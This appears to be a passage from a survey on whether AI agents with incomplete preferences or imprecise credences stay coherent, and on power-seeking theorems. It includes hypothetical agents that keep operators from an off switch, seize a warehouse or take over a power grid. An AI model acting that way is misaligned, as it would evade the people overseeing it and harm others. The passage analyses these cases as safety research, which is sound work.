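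Peden and colleagues used simulations to test different ways of learning. Their players bet on coins whose chance of heads was 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. In each of a test's 1,000 games, the players saw four more tosses and a randomly chosen price, then bet on heads, bet on tails or abstained. The expected profit was the probability of heads minus the price for a bet on heads, and the price minus that probability for a bet on tails.

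In Bradley's notation, the precise player started with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 2$. The imprecise player's functions ranged from $\gamma = 0.01$ to $\gamma = 0.99$, and the two most extreme had $\lambda = 100$. The imprecise player scored each bet by adding three-quarters of the bet's highest expected profit to one-quarter of its lowest. This rule had worked best for such players in earlier studies. The precise player did about as well as the imprecise one on moderately biased coins and better on extremely biased ones.

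The researchers explain the difference with an example in which the true chance of heads is 0.9, the price is 0.7, and eight of the first nine tosses have landed heads. The precise player's credence in heads is 0.82, so it correctly bets on heads. The imprecise player's credences still range from 0.08 to 0.98, and under its rule it bets on tails.

This mistake may have more to do with slow learning than with imprecision. A precise player with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 100$ would have a credence in heads of only 0.53 and would also bet on tails. If the imprecise player's functions had the same values of $\gamma$ but a $\lambda$ of 2, their credences would range from 0.73 to 0.91, and every function would favour heads. The simulation is good evidence against credal sets whose members learn slowly, but much weaker evidence against credal sets in general.

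Peden and colleagues also tested two other update rules. One, Alpha Cut, drops every probability function that assigned the evidence less than a set fraction (here 75%) of the highest probability any function assigned it. With this rule, a player can learn even when it starts with a completely open range, but the rule did no better than ordinary updating in the simulation, and it can lead to a sure loss. After three heads and one tail, an Alpha Cut player could pay 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if the next toss lands heads and another 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if it lands tails, spending 1.2 to win 1. The player overvalues both tickets because it cuts its set differently when considering each one.

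The other rule, Calibration, uses a statistical confidence interval around the observed frequency of heads. With suitable settings, a player using this rule started with a range of 0 to 1 and matched the precise player. But a Calibration player can suffer a Dutch book over a series of bets unless its earlier choices constrain its later ones. None of the imprecise players beat the precise player overall.

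### Going with a best guess

Elga points out that settling on a best guess and maximising expected utility would defeat the purpose of having imprecise credences. An agent with a range of 0.1 to 0.8 could use the midpoint of 0.45 and would then accept both of Elga's bets. But it would also pay up to exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, and if its evidence is too thin to support a credence of exactly 0.45, it is also too thin to support that price.

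The best guess can also depend on how one describes the problem. Bradley discusses an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubic boxes with sides of up to two metres. With no other information, the probability that the next box has sides shorter than one metre seems to be 1/2. But a box has sides shorter than one metre exactly when its faces are smaller than one square metre, and because the faces can be up to four square metres, the probability of that seems to be 1/4. Averaging the functions in a credal set raises the same difficulty, because someone has to decide how much weight each function gets.

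Defenders of imprecise credences add that having to act doesn't show that an agent has a precise belief. Someone forced to name a probability can say 0.45 without having a credence of exactly 0.45. And if an agent's beliefs about the consequences leave two actions unranked, the agent can choose between them on other grounds, such as a promise or a rule against harming people, rather than let a faint hunch about the distant future decide.

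The most serious objection is that hunches contain information. Skilled forecasters who give precise probabilities for geopolitical events do much better than chance, even when the evidence is unclear. If an agent's guesses are right slightly more often than not, it will do worse over many decisions by ignoring them. Refusing to guess also rules out very few actions when the distant future matters, since a wide credal set will usually contain some probability functions on which one action is better and others on which the alternative is better.

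Defenders of imprecise credences reply that success in forecasting elections is weak evidence that hunches work for unprecedented events, where they might be consistently biased. They also argue that saying guessing does better on average already assumes probabilities for the problems an agent will face. This second reply is weaker for a trained AI system, because its training presents problems with certain frequencies and scores the results. Training is therefore likely to favour best guesses wherever feedback is plentiful. Imprecise credences are more likely to persist on questions that training never scores, such as the long-term effects of an action nobody has tried.

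## Whether agents would complete their own preferences

An agent with preferential gaps can avoid every money pump if it plans ahead. But it might still do better on average without the gaps. If so, the agent, or whoever trains it, would have a reason to remove them.

### A committee of vetoes

In 2019 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth defended incomplete preferences in his essay *Why Subagents?*. He described an agent that keeps whichever of two pizzas it already has. Nobody can exploit it because it never trades, but no utility function over toppings describes its choices. Wentworth proposed treating such an agent as a committee in which each member has its own utility function and can veto any change. The members' utility functions correspond to the set that Dubra and colleagues used, and the veto adds Bewley's inertia, because the committee keeps what it has unless every member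 agrees to change.

Traders in a financial market accept only the deals they like, so an outsider can't drain the market of money through a cycle of trades. But the market may have no single utility function, because the trades it will accept depend on how earlier trades distributed the wealth.

Wentworth changed his mind after Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, argued that the committee members would make deals with one another. Wentworth and David Lorell set out the new argument in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

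### The contract

In their example, John and David share a pizza. Strangers offer to swap it for one with a different topping, and the pair accept only if both prefer the new one.

Three of the toppings matter for the argument, and the two men give them these utilities:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So the pair never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

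Wentworth and Lorell suggest that John and David sign a contract before any offers arrive. John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. This could hurt one of them if the two offers aren't equally common, so each gives up his veto only with some probability. They choose the probabilities so that the chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same. The only net effect is to make pepperoni more likely and mushroom less likely.

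Suppose the pair are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they start with mushroom, there is a 20% chance that someone offers anchovy. If they start with anchovy, there is a 60% chance that someone offers pepperoni. No other offers arrive. Their expected utilities are:

| Plan | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Accept only the anchovy | 2.2 | 1.4 |
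| Accept only the pepperoni | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Accept both | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Accept the anchovy, and the pepperoni with probability 1/3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

If both men simply give up their vetoes, David does worse than before. With the randomised contract in the last row, the pair gain an anchovy pizza with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and lose one with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.1. They still have anchovy half the time, but they have mushroom only 40% of the time and pepperoni the other 10%. Each man's expected utility rises by 0.1.

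The contract also makes the pair act as one utility maximiser. If David's utilities get twice as much weight, the pair's average utility is 1.33 for mushroom and 2.33 for anchovy and pepperoni alike. An agent with this utility function would always swap mushroom for anchovy. It would be indifferent about swapping anchovy for pepperoni, so it could let a random number decide, as the contract requires.

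Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is possible whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them, the pattern that defines a preferential gap. If no such trio exists, the options fall into groups, with no preferences inside a group and a consistent ranking between groups. Numbering the groups in order gives a utility function. They conclude that preferences with gaps are unstable, because some further contract could always improve on them.

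The argument needs several things to be true:

- The members look ahead when they sign the contract, even though they ignore the future when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is odd, but they think it fits cases where a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent.
- They agree on the odds. If David put the chance of the anchovy offer at 5% while John still put it at 20%, no choice of probabilities would give both of them an expected gain. They might get round this by also betting on which offers will arrive.
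- They can bind themselves. Once the pair have an anchovy pizza, David would rather keep it than honour the contract.
- The contract costs less than it gains them, which here is 0.1 each.

Every relevant trade must also have some chance of happening. If nobody will ever offer pepperoni for anchovy, the contract can't help. Some changes, such as a death, can never be reversed by a trade. A reader of the essay added that bargaining can fail even when contracts are free. By the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, a buyer and a seller who each have private information about what a good is worth to them can't always complete a trade that would benefit both. This is a bigger obstacle for separate traders than for a single AI system, which could inspect all its own utility functions.

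### Thornley's replies

In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that the argument covers only agents that veto trades one at a time. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which an agent compares whole sequences of trades. The agent rejects a sequence if another available sequence is at least as good according to all its utility functions and better according to at least one, and it chooses arbitrarily among the rest. Suppose an agent has mushroom and knows it can trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. It will make the first trade without any contract, because keeping mushroom is worse than getting pepperoni according to both functions.

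An agent that doesn't foresee the pepperoni may keep its mushroom. But it won't know that it missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compared this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

Wentworth answered that agents can think about the future without knowing which trades they will be offered. Thornley replied that an agent can treat an uncertain future as a gamble. If there is a 50% chance that the agent will be offered pepperoni, and it would accept with probability *p*, then swapping mushroom for anchovy leads to pepperoni with probability 0.5*p* and to anchovy otherwise. The agent can compare this gamble with keeping the mushroom.

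Judging by the pizza numbers, this reply seems to be a large concession. Refusing both offers is one of four definite plans, and none of the other three is better for both David and John, so an agent that compared only definite plans might go on refusing. If it also considers randomised plans, the contract beats refusing both, and the Caprice Rule forbids the refusal. Each plan the rule permits maximises some weighted average of the two utility functions, just as each undominated plan for Elga's bets fits some prior. So the agent avoids the loss by adopting a plan that a utility maximiser could also have chosen. But the rule doesn't determine the weights. It permits accepting only the anchovy, which favours David, and accepting both offers, which favours John. Someone who knew both utility functions still couldn't predict which plan the agent would adopt.

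Thornley also showed that completing a short-sighted agent's preferences doesn't always help. Suppose an ice cream eater who never looks ahead chooses between plain mint and pistachio. In half of all shops, customers who take pistachio can later swap it for mint with chips. In the other half, customers who take mint can later swap it for pistachio with nuts. An eater who takes mint with probability *p* misses an improved version of their flavour with probability

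$$0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5,$$

whatever the value of *p*. A designer who made the eater always choose mint, or always choose pistachio, would achieve nothing. If 60% of shops were of the first kind, always choosing pistachio would cut the risk to 40%. Cutting it further would take foresight, and an eater with foresight could follow the Caprice Rule.

His other reply is that a far-sighted designer may want to preserve the gaps if they make an agent easier to shut down. However, Thornley acknowledged that the agent itself may not share this reason. Turning a gap into a preference never makes the agent choose something it currently likes less, so it has no objection to the change. Another reader thought the change would also be small, since the agent would need only a rule for breaking ties.

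### Trammelling

Wentworth suspected that the Caprice Rule gradually completes an agent's preferences, with each arbitrary choice adding a preference that the agent must respect later. Thornley agreed that this could happen if the agent faced a wide enough range of choices, but thought it might take a very long time or never finish. Petersen calls this process trammelling, and says in the discussion of *What's hard about the shutdown problem* that he made up the term.

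*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues that trammelling depends on what the agent knows about its future choices, and that none occurs if the agent knows them or at least has probabilities for them. The paper gives the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, which are equally far away in different directions. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict where it will end up. But the mule chose its direction arbitrarily, so continuing to the hay doesn't mean that it prefers hay to water. This part of the paper's case is a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

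Petersen has proofs for agents that face choices they had never considered, as long as no chance events are involved. If these choices add no new options, the agent still chooses arbitrarily among the options that were acceptable at the start. New options can cause some trammelling. Suppose the ice cream eater swaps mint with chips for pistachio, and the vendor then unexpectedly offers plain mint. Under a version of Petersen's rule that covers unexpected choices, the eater refuses, as if they preferred pistachio to plain mint.

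Trammelling can remove many gaps, but not all. Suppose the eater can compare any two mint flavours and any two pistachio flavours, but can't compare a mint flavour with a pistachio one. No flavour is better than the best mint or the best pistachio, so no past choice can rule either of them out. However many surprises the eater meets, their choice between those two remains arbitrary. With more families of flavours, at least one option from each family stays open.

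### Permissible plans and actual behaviour

Wentworth objected that Petersen had removed the problem only by definition. On his reading, an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences, so all the trammelling happens in the first step. Suppose one permissible plan ends with the agent's off switch pressed and another ends with it unpressed. The agent might pick the second plan and keep its operators away from the switch, even though it could have picked the first.

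Petersen replied that we can tell what an agent would spend resources on from which outcomes it finds permissible. If it finds several outcomes equally permissible, it doesn't mind which of them becomes more likely, so it has no reason to spend resources on changing the odds. He added that a single choice reveals little about the next one, since someone who picks pistachio ice cream over mint chip today might do the opposite tomorrow.

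Another participant in the discussion described a harder case. An agent has plain mint and can swap it for pistachio, which it knows it can then swap for mint with chips. Under Petersen's rule, the agent will always make the first swap, because keeping plain mint is worse than getting mint with chips. Petersen correctly pointed out that the agent may still finish with either pistachio or mint with chips, so the gap between those two remains. But the agent reliably gives up plain mint for pistachio, despite the gap between them, because the swap can lead to mint with chips, so gaps alone don't prevent this kind of steering.

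Wentworth eventually settled on a behavioural test. A safe agent would spend resources to get improvements on either side of the gap, but not to move from one side to the other. It was still unclear whether highly capable agents using Petersen's rule would pass. Petersen was optimistic, but he had not yet formally analysed his rule in combination with the other conditions Thornley places on a shutdownable agent.

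The behavioural test is better for assessing safety, since any harm would come from what the agent does. Permissibility matters to the extent that it predicts behaviour, which depends on how long the agent's plans last. An agent that makes a new plan every hour will often reveal the gaps in its preferences, while one that makes a plan for a year may act like an expected utility maximiser until the year ends.

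### Self-modification, training and the market

An agent could change its own preferences, training could change them, or a market could favour agents with complete preferences. These pressures work differently, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

An agent would complete its own preferences only if it could change itself or bind its future choices, and expected the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. The argument that agents would do this is theoretical. An agent that considers trades one at a time could gain from completing its preferences, if something made it look ahead for long enough to see this. An agent that already plans well has nothing to gain, so even a small drawback should deter it. But if it were rewriting itself for another reason, such as to save computation, it would have no reason to keep its preferences incomplete.

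Training doesn't require the agent to foresee or agree to anything. It also avoids the bargaining problem, because the reward function sets the weights. If the reward in the pizza example were the sum of David's and John's utilities, accepting both offers would earn 3.9 on average, compared with 3.5 for refusing both and 3.7 for the randomised contract. Training would favour accepting both, even though David would be worse off than if the pair refused both offers.

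This pressure has the most evidence. Ordinarily trained agents showed almost no randomness when choosing between shutdown times, and larger language models fit a single utility function more closely, although such a fit can hide gaps in their preferences. But which way the pressure pushes depends on what developers reward. Thornley has proposed a training method that reduces an agent's reward each time it repeats an earlier choice of shutdown time, while erasing its memory of those choices. Such an agent does best by choosing at random, like the forgetful agent that earned rewards for varying its ice cream. So training can, in principle, create gaps as well as remove them.

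The evidence on markets is mixed. Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a challenge to economists, most of whom deny that real markets behave like a single agent. If the economists are right, traders are missing deals that would benefit them all, and anyone who arranged them could take a share of the gains. One reader imagined an entrepreneur visiting neighbours who block each other's building projects and persuading each to give up some vetoes at random. Such opportunities seem to persist, which suggests that the contracts are expensive or hard to arrange. Company boards with circular majority preferences also survive in competitive industries.

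Market pressure for AI agents to have complete preferences would come mainly from customers. They would probably abandon an agent that kept missing obvious gains, but they might never notice a gap in its preferences that did them no harm. Some might even pay more for a system they could reliably switch off. The market could therefore favour agents that plan well without favouring agents with complete preferences.

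### Whether an imprecise agent would settle on one prior

The contract argument can also apply to beliefs if we treat each probability function in a credal set as a committee member with a veto. When the committee is offered Elga's two bets, a member with a credence of 0.8 in H vetoes bet A and a member with a credence of 0.1 vetoes bet B, so the committee refuses both. If the two members give up their vetoes together, the committee makes a certain $5, so both members gain without using random numbers.

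The resulting choices again look like those of a single maximiser. Because the members share one utility function, averaging their expected utilities is the same as averaging their probabilities and then calculating expected utility. For example, equal weights on 0.1 and 0.8 give a credence of 0.45, at which both bets are worth taking. An agent that kept to such a plan for its whole life would act as if it had settled on one prior. As evidence came in, the members that had assigned it the highest probability would gain influence over the agent's choices.

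Beliefs may converge more easily than tastes, because evidence can narrow a credal set but may never settle whether pistachio is better than mint. But the contract argument assumes that the members assign the same odds to future offers. Members of a credal set assign different probabilities by definition, and if they differ on which bets the agent will be offered, there may be no contract acceptable to all of them.

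A maximin agent's preferences are already complete, but its choices need not fit a stable prior. The earlier bets paid 1 for or against an event with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent's best random plan was to toss a fair coin between them, which an expected utility maximiser with a credence of 0.5 could also do. If the prize for the bet on the event doubles, the maximin agent's best plan is to take that bet with probability 1/3 and the other with probability 2/3, which has an expected utility of 2/3 whatever the event's probability. This plan fits a credence of 1/3. An observer who had inferred a credence of 0.5 from the first choice would have predicted that the agent would always bet on the event. The agent's apparent prior changed because the stakes changed, although it learned nothing about the event.

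## What remains of goal-directedness and power-seeking

Some capable agents may keep their preferential gaps or credal sets. This would matter for safety if it made them less likely to pursue goals single-mindedly and gather power along the way. We have to start the comparison with expected utility maximisers, because expected utility theory alone predicts less about them than the coherence argument requires.

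### Utility functions without goals

Any behaviour maximises some utility function, as Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). For example, a harmless robot that lies on the floor and twitches maximises expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to every history in which it makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to every other history.

This works because a utility function can depend on the whole course of events. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't fallen for a money pump, because they wanted the trip. To predict that an agent will gather resources, we must also assume that its utility depends on something like the number of paperclips in the world, and not on its exact movements. Many of the stranger utility functions would need a look-up table too large to build. But a short program can make a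 robot twitch, so complexity doesn't rule out all the harmless utility functions.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies that coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. What happens inside the agent also matters. In one example, an assistant bot buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The bot might have wanted that exact sequence. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently, then both the bot and its makers have a reason to fix the inconsistency. Grace expects real systems to start with ordinary goals such as money, points or clicks. Removing their inconsistencies would probably make them pursue those goals more efficiently, and is unlikely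 to make them value twitching.

Another of Grace's examples is close to a preferential gap. A creature doesn't mind whether or not it buys a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls. Grace thinks that reform would probably lead it to value a red ball at about twelve blue ones, and that it would then waste less. A creature that buys at fifteen and sells at ten loses five blue balls each time. But like the ice cream eater, it could avoid this loss and keep its gap if it remembered its past trades.

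Grace doesn't know how strong this force is, and notes that humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years. The claim is much weaker than the original coherence argument, but more plausible. It also allows for goal-directed agents with incomplete preferences, since an agent can care about ordinary outcomes without being able to rank them all.

### Paperclips and staples

Suppose an agent wants both paperclips and staples but has no exchange rate between them. We can model it with the utility functions

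$$u_w = w\times\text{paperclips}+(1-w)\times\text{staples},$$

one for every weight $w$ from 0 to 1. The agent has 10 of each, written (10, 10). Every function gives (20, 20) a higher score, so the agent prefers it and will work to get there. Moving to (20, 9) instead would change its utility by

$$10w-(1-w)=11w-1,$$

which is positive when $w$ is above 1/11 and negative when it is below. The agent has a gap between (10, 10) and (20, 9), so it may decline the extra paperclips.

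This gap exists only because some of the functions assign more value to one staple than to ten paperclips. If the weights ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, every function would rank (20, 9) higher and the agent would take it. An agent with even a rough exchange rate has gaps only between options that are fairly close in value.

Gaps in an agent's preferences do even less to stop it from gathering resources that serve all its ends. Suppose a unit of wire makes either one paperclip or one staple. Whatever the agent would make from 20 units, it could make more of both from 40, so it prefers 40 units even if it doesn't know what it will make. It would give up one paperclip and one staple for 20 extra units, because it could turn them into ten of each. Money, energy and computing power are like wire in this respect.

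A gap may also fail to stop an agent that plans ahead. This agent will take (20, 9) if that is a step towards (20, 20), just as the ice cream eater trades plain mint for pistachio to get mint with chips.

Credal sets have similar effects. Suppose an agent with a utility of 10 can try to seize a warehouse. Success would give it a utility of 20 and failure 0, and its probability of success ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected utility of trying then ranges from 6 to 14, so there is a gap between trying and not trying. If success were worth 40, the range would be 12 to 28, and the agent would prefer to try. It would also prefer to try if failure left it no worse off. Gaps therefore block power-seeking only where the agent gains under some of its utilities or probabilities but not under others.

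Safety would benefit most from gaps between an agent's projects and other people's interests. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an AI system might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. They compare it to a state that seeks power but cares at least modestly about people in other states. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) similarly distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what it will pursue. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

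A modest concern for people may not stop an expected utility maximiser from harming them. If its utility rises steadily with the number of paperclips, it will sacrifice any fixed amount of human welfare for enough paperclips. But if an agent has a set of utility functions and one of them counts only human welfare, no number of paperclips could make it prefer a plan that reduced that welfare. Maximality would still permit the plan, so the agent would reliably refuse it only if it also followed a rule such as Bewley's inertia. Someone would also have to get the right function into the set, because an agent whose functions all ignored people would harm them whenever doing so served every function.

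### Power as a wider range of options

The wire example illustrates a more general result. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. He represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random from a distribution that favours no outcome over any other.

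If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, a random expected utility maximiser is more likely than not to choose the position with more lotteries. If that position extends the range in every direction, so that the agent could improve at least slightly on any lottery it had before, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get there.

Tarsney assumes that the agent has a single utility function, though he doubts the usual coherence argument for this. His stronger result holds without the assumption, as long as the agent prefers at least one lottery $X$ to another lottery $Y$. Let $l$ be any lottery available in the weaker position. In the stronger position, the agent can also get

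$$l^{+}=l+\varepsilon\,(X-Y),$$

which shifts a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ away from the outcomes of $Y$ and towards those of $X$. No function in the set scores $X$ below $Y$, and at least one scores it higher, so the agent prefers $l^{+}$ to $l$. Every plan that goes through the weaker position is therefore worse than some plan that goes through the stronger one. However many gaps the agent has, it will choose the stronger position if it plans ahead.

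If the stronger position only adds a few lotteries, choosing it is always permissible, but choosing the weaker one may be permissible too. Tarsney argues that survival always adds options, because a surviving agent can still do nothing, and that it typically extends their range in every direction, so his stronger result usually applies. But this assumes that surviving and doing nothing has the same outcomes as being shut down. An agent with preference gaps between shutting down earlier and later distinguishes between the two, so it need not prefer to survive.

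Gaps also affect how much risk an agent will take to gain power. Suppose the paperclip and staple agent can gamble its (10, 10) on a plan that yields (20, 11) if it works and nothing if it fails. Gambling has higher expected utility on the function that counts only paperclips if the chance of failure is below 1/2, and on the function that counts only staples if it is below 1/11. The agent therefore prefers to gamble only when the chance of failure is below about 9%. Between 9% and 50% it has a gap, and above 50% it prefers to keep what it has. An expected utility maximiser that weighted the two goods equally would gamble at any risk below about 35%.

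Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome and have an equal chance of each of the others. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that considers only one outcome bad will choose the first position so that it can eliminate that outcome. An agent that considers only one outcome good will choose the second so that it can make that outcome more likely. Ranking either position as more powerful would therefore predict only one of these choices. This incompleteness is in the observer's ranking and can remain even when an agent's preferences are complete. But an agent with one utility function of each kind would itself have a preferential gap between the two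 positions.

The ranking problem matters less if an agent could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects this to tempt most expected utility maximisers unless they already have good prospects or the downsides are very large. Gaps in an agent's preferences wouldn't remove the temptation, because nearly absolute power can serve every utility function in the set. His results are much less predictive in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. He adds that one agent's power needn't come at another's expense. For example, if a group of friends would all accept any pizza toppings that one of them suggests, each has absolute power over the order.

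### Random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds a weaker tendency to seek power, largely because he allows agents to care about their actions as well as the outcomes. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi may not want to stop calculating to seize resources, even if it could use them later. If such desires are random, the agent is equally likely to prefer either action in any single decision between two actions with different expected consequences.

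He finds that random agents tend to favour actions that leave less to chance, preserve their current desires, and keep more choices open. To illustrate the last of these biases, he describes an agent that can each day take that day's prize or wait for a different one the next day. With ten equally promising prizes, a random agent has a 10% chance of liking the first one best, so it has a 90% chance of waiting.

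We can test these results by giving the agent several independent random utility functions. With two functions, the agent prefers the first of two actions with probability 1/4, prefers the second with probability 1/4, and has a gap with probability 1/2. With five, the probability of a gap is about 94%. Predictions about single choices between two actions were already weak, and they now depend almost entirely on how the agent chooses when it has a gap.

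The bias towards waiting is more robust, because most of it comes from the number of options rather than from completeness. With two utility functions, taking the first of ten prizes is permissible when no other prize is better under both, which happens about 29% of the time. If the agent picks at random from all the permissible prizes, it still has exactly a 90% chance of waiting, since each of the ten prizes is equally likely to be picked. If it tosses a coin between taking and waiting whenever both are permissible, it waits about 85% of the time.

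Gallow argues that this bias alone doesn't show that AI would endanger humanity. An agent that wants more choices might play Russian roulette if surviving each round gave it another decision and the safe option ended the game. Eliminating humans might leave it with fewer choices, because other agents give it decisions to make. He concludes that an argument for catastrophe needs evidence about the desires AI systems will actually have.

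### Retargetable agents

Turner and colleagues had earlier shown that most reward functions favour keeping options open, but their proof assumed an agent that maximised its reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a broader condition, retargetability. A way of choosing is retargetable from a smaller group of outcomes to a larger one if, whenever it favours the smaller group, rearranging the agent's utilities makes it favour the larger group.

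They illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish with either an apple or a cherry. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and being killed has the highest utility in only two of them. An agent that maximises utility therefore survives in the other four.

An agent that minimises utility also survives in four of them. The result also covers agents that choose at random but favour better options, take the best of a few drawn options, accept any option above a threshold, or choose at random from the top fraction of options. Turner and Tadepalli extend it to any procedure that depends only on each option's expected utility. It doesn't cover an agent that always makes the same choice.

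Their theorem doesn't directly cover maximality, E-admissibility or maximin, since an option no longer has a single expected utility. But a similar counting argument works for any rule that distinguishes outcomes only by their utilities. If such a rule makes the ghost more likely than both fruits combined, then swapping the ghost's and the apple's utilities in every utility function makes the apple more likely than the ghost.

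The argument can fail if the agent treats the status quo specially or can't control which fruit it gets. For example, an agent might have two exactly opposed utility functions, so that an outcome worth 10 under one is worth 0 under the other. It then has a gap between every pair of outcomes, however the numbers are assigned. The table shows how many of the six assignments favour each result.

| How the agent chooses | Favour the ghost | Favour fruit | Evenly split |
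|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| At random from outcomes worth at least 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Opposed functions, gaps settled at random | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Opposed functions, keeps its course towards the ghost | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximin, with no idea which fruit it will get | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The fourth agent keeps going left because no change is better under all of its functions. The maximin agent values going right at the utility of the worse fruit, so it chooses the ghost whenever the ghost isn't the worst outcome. An agent that can choose among outcomes tends to prefer options with more of them, but a maximin agent that can't choose may avoid those options.

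Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the early learning algorithm DQN couldn't find its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could train it to leave. Algorithms that explore better can learn to go wherever the rewards are. Developers want this flexibility, and it is hard to see how they could remove it completely and still have a useful general agent.

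Thorstad thinks we can learn little about real agents from these theorems, because an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He also shows that the result depends on how one counts states. Suppose we replace the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. By the same counting argument, most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If that is right, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if the argument fails because the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

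Later work by Krakovna and Kramar takes training into account, but assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that learning carries over to similar situations. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen one before. This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as probability estimates, though it doesn't show that training will instil the right values. The objection applies whether or not an agent's preferences are complete, so what the agent learns in training may matter more than completeness.

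### Worst-case agents

Infra-Bayesianism, which the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is the most developed theory of agents that learn with credal sets and choose by the maximin rule. It addresses a problem with ordinary Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner spreads its probability over complete models of its environment, and the standard guarantees assume that one of those models is true. But the real world may be too complex for the learner to hold a complete model of it, because it contains the learner itself and other agents at least as complicated.

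An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Suppose an agent has to predict a sequence of bits. Every second bit is 0, and the others come from a process too complex for the agent to model. The hypothesis "every second bit is 0" is a credal set containing every probability function that gives this probability 1. The agent can guess 0 for every second bit and toss a fair coin for the others. If it scores 1 for each correct guess, this guarantees an average expected score of 0.75 per bit, however the other bits are generated, as long as they don't depend on the result of the toss.

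An agent with several such hypotheses $H_1, H_2, \ldots$ gives each a prior weight $\zeta_i$ and chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\sum_i \zeta_i \min_{\mu\in H_i} E_{\mu}^{\pi}[U],$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the environments that each hypothesis allows. The typical learning guarantee is that if the real environment fits one of the hypotheses, the agent will eventually do about as well as the best worst-case policy for that hypothesis. This requires that the agent can learn which hypothesis fits without making an irreversible mistake. To stop it from abandoning its plans, the theory also has the agent keep track of the utility it expected from possibilities that the evidence has since ruled out.

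Appel and Kosoy extended these guarantees in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), which allows the environment to act as an adversary within the limits set by a hypothesis. They didn't address how to efficiently compute policies that meet the guarantees. The guarantees concern the agent's own utility, so they don't limit what it may do to people.

Whether a worst-case agent is cautious depends on where it sees the worst case. Suppose an agent's factory gives it a utility of 10. Expanding into an unfamiliar region would give it 20 if the expansion succeeded and 0 if it failed, and the probability of success is between 0.3 and 0.7. Separately, there is a probability between 0 and 0.5 that a rival will cut off the factory's electricity, which would reduce the agent's utility to 0. Taking control of the power grid would remove this threat but lower its utility by 2. The table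 compares this agent with an expected utility maximiser that has a credence of 0.6 that the expansion would succeed and 0.1 that the rival will cut off the electricity.

| Option | Lowest expected utility | Expected utility with precise credences |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing factory | 10 | 10 |
| Expand | 6 | 12 |
| Leave the grid alone | 5 | 9 |
| Take control of the grid | 8 | 8 |

The expected utility maximiser expands into the new region and leaves the grid alone, whereas the maximin agent stays out of the region but takes control of the grid to insure itself against the rival. The maximin agent's choice depends on how reliable the takeover is. If the probability of success could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1, and failure left the agent with nothing, the takeover's lowest expected utility would be 4.8, and the agent would leave the grid alone.

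*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is pessimistic mainly about new kinds of action. The agent ranks its models of the world by their probability given the evidence, then selects from the most probable down until their combined probability passes a threshold. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. A higher threshold includes more models and makes the agent more pessimistic.

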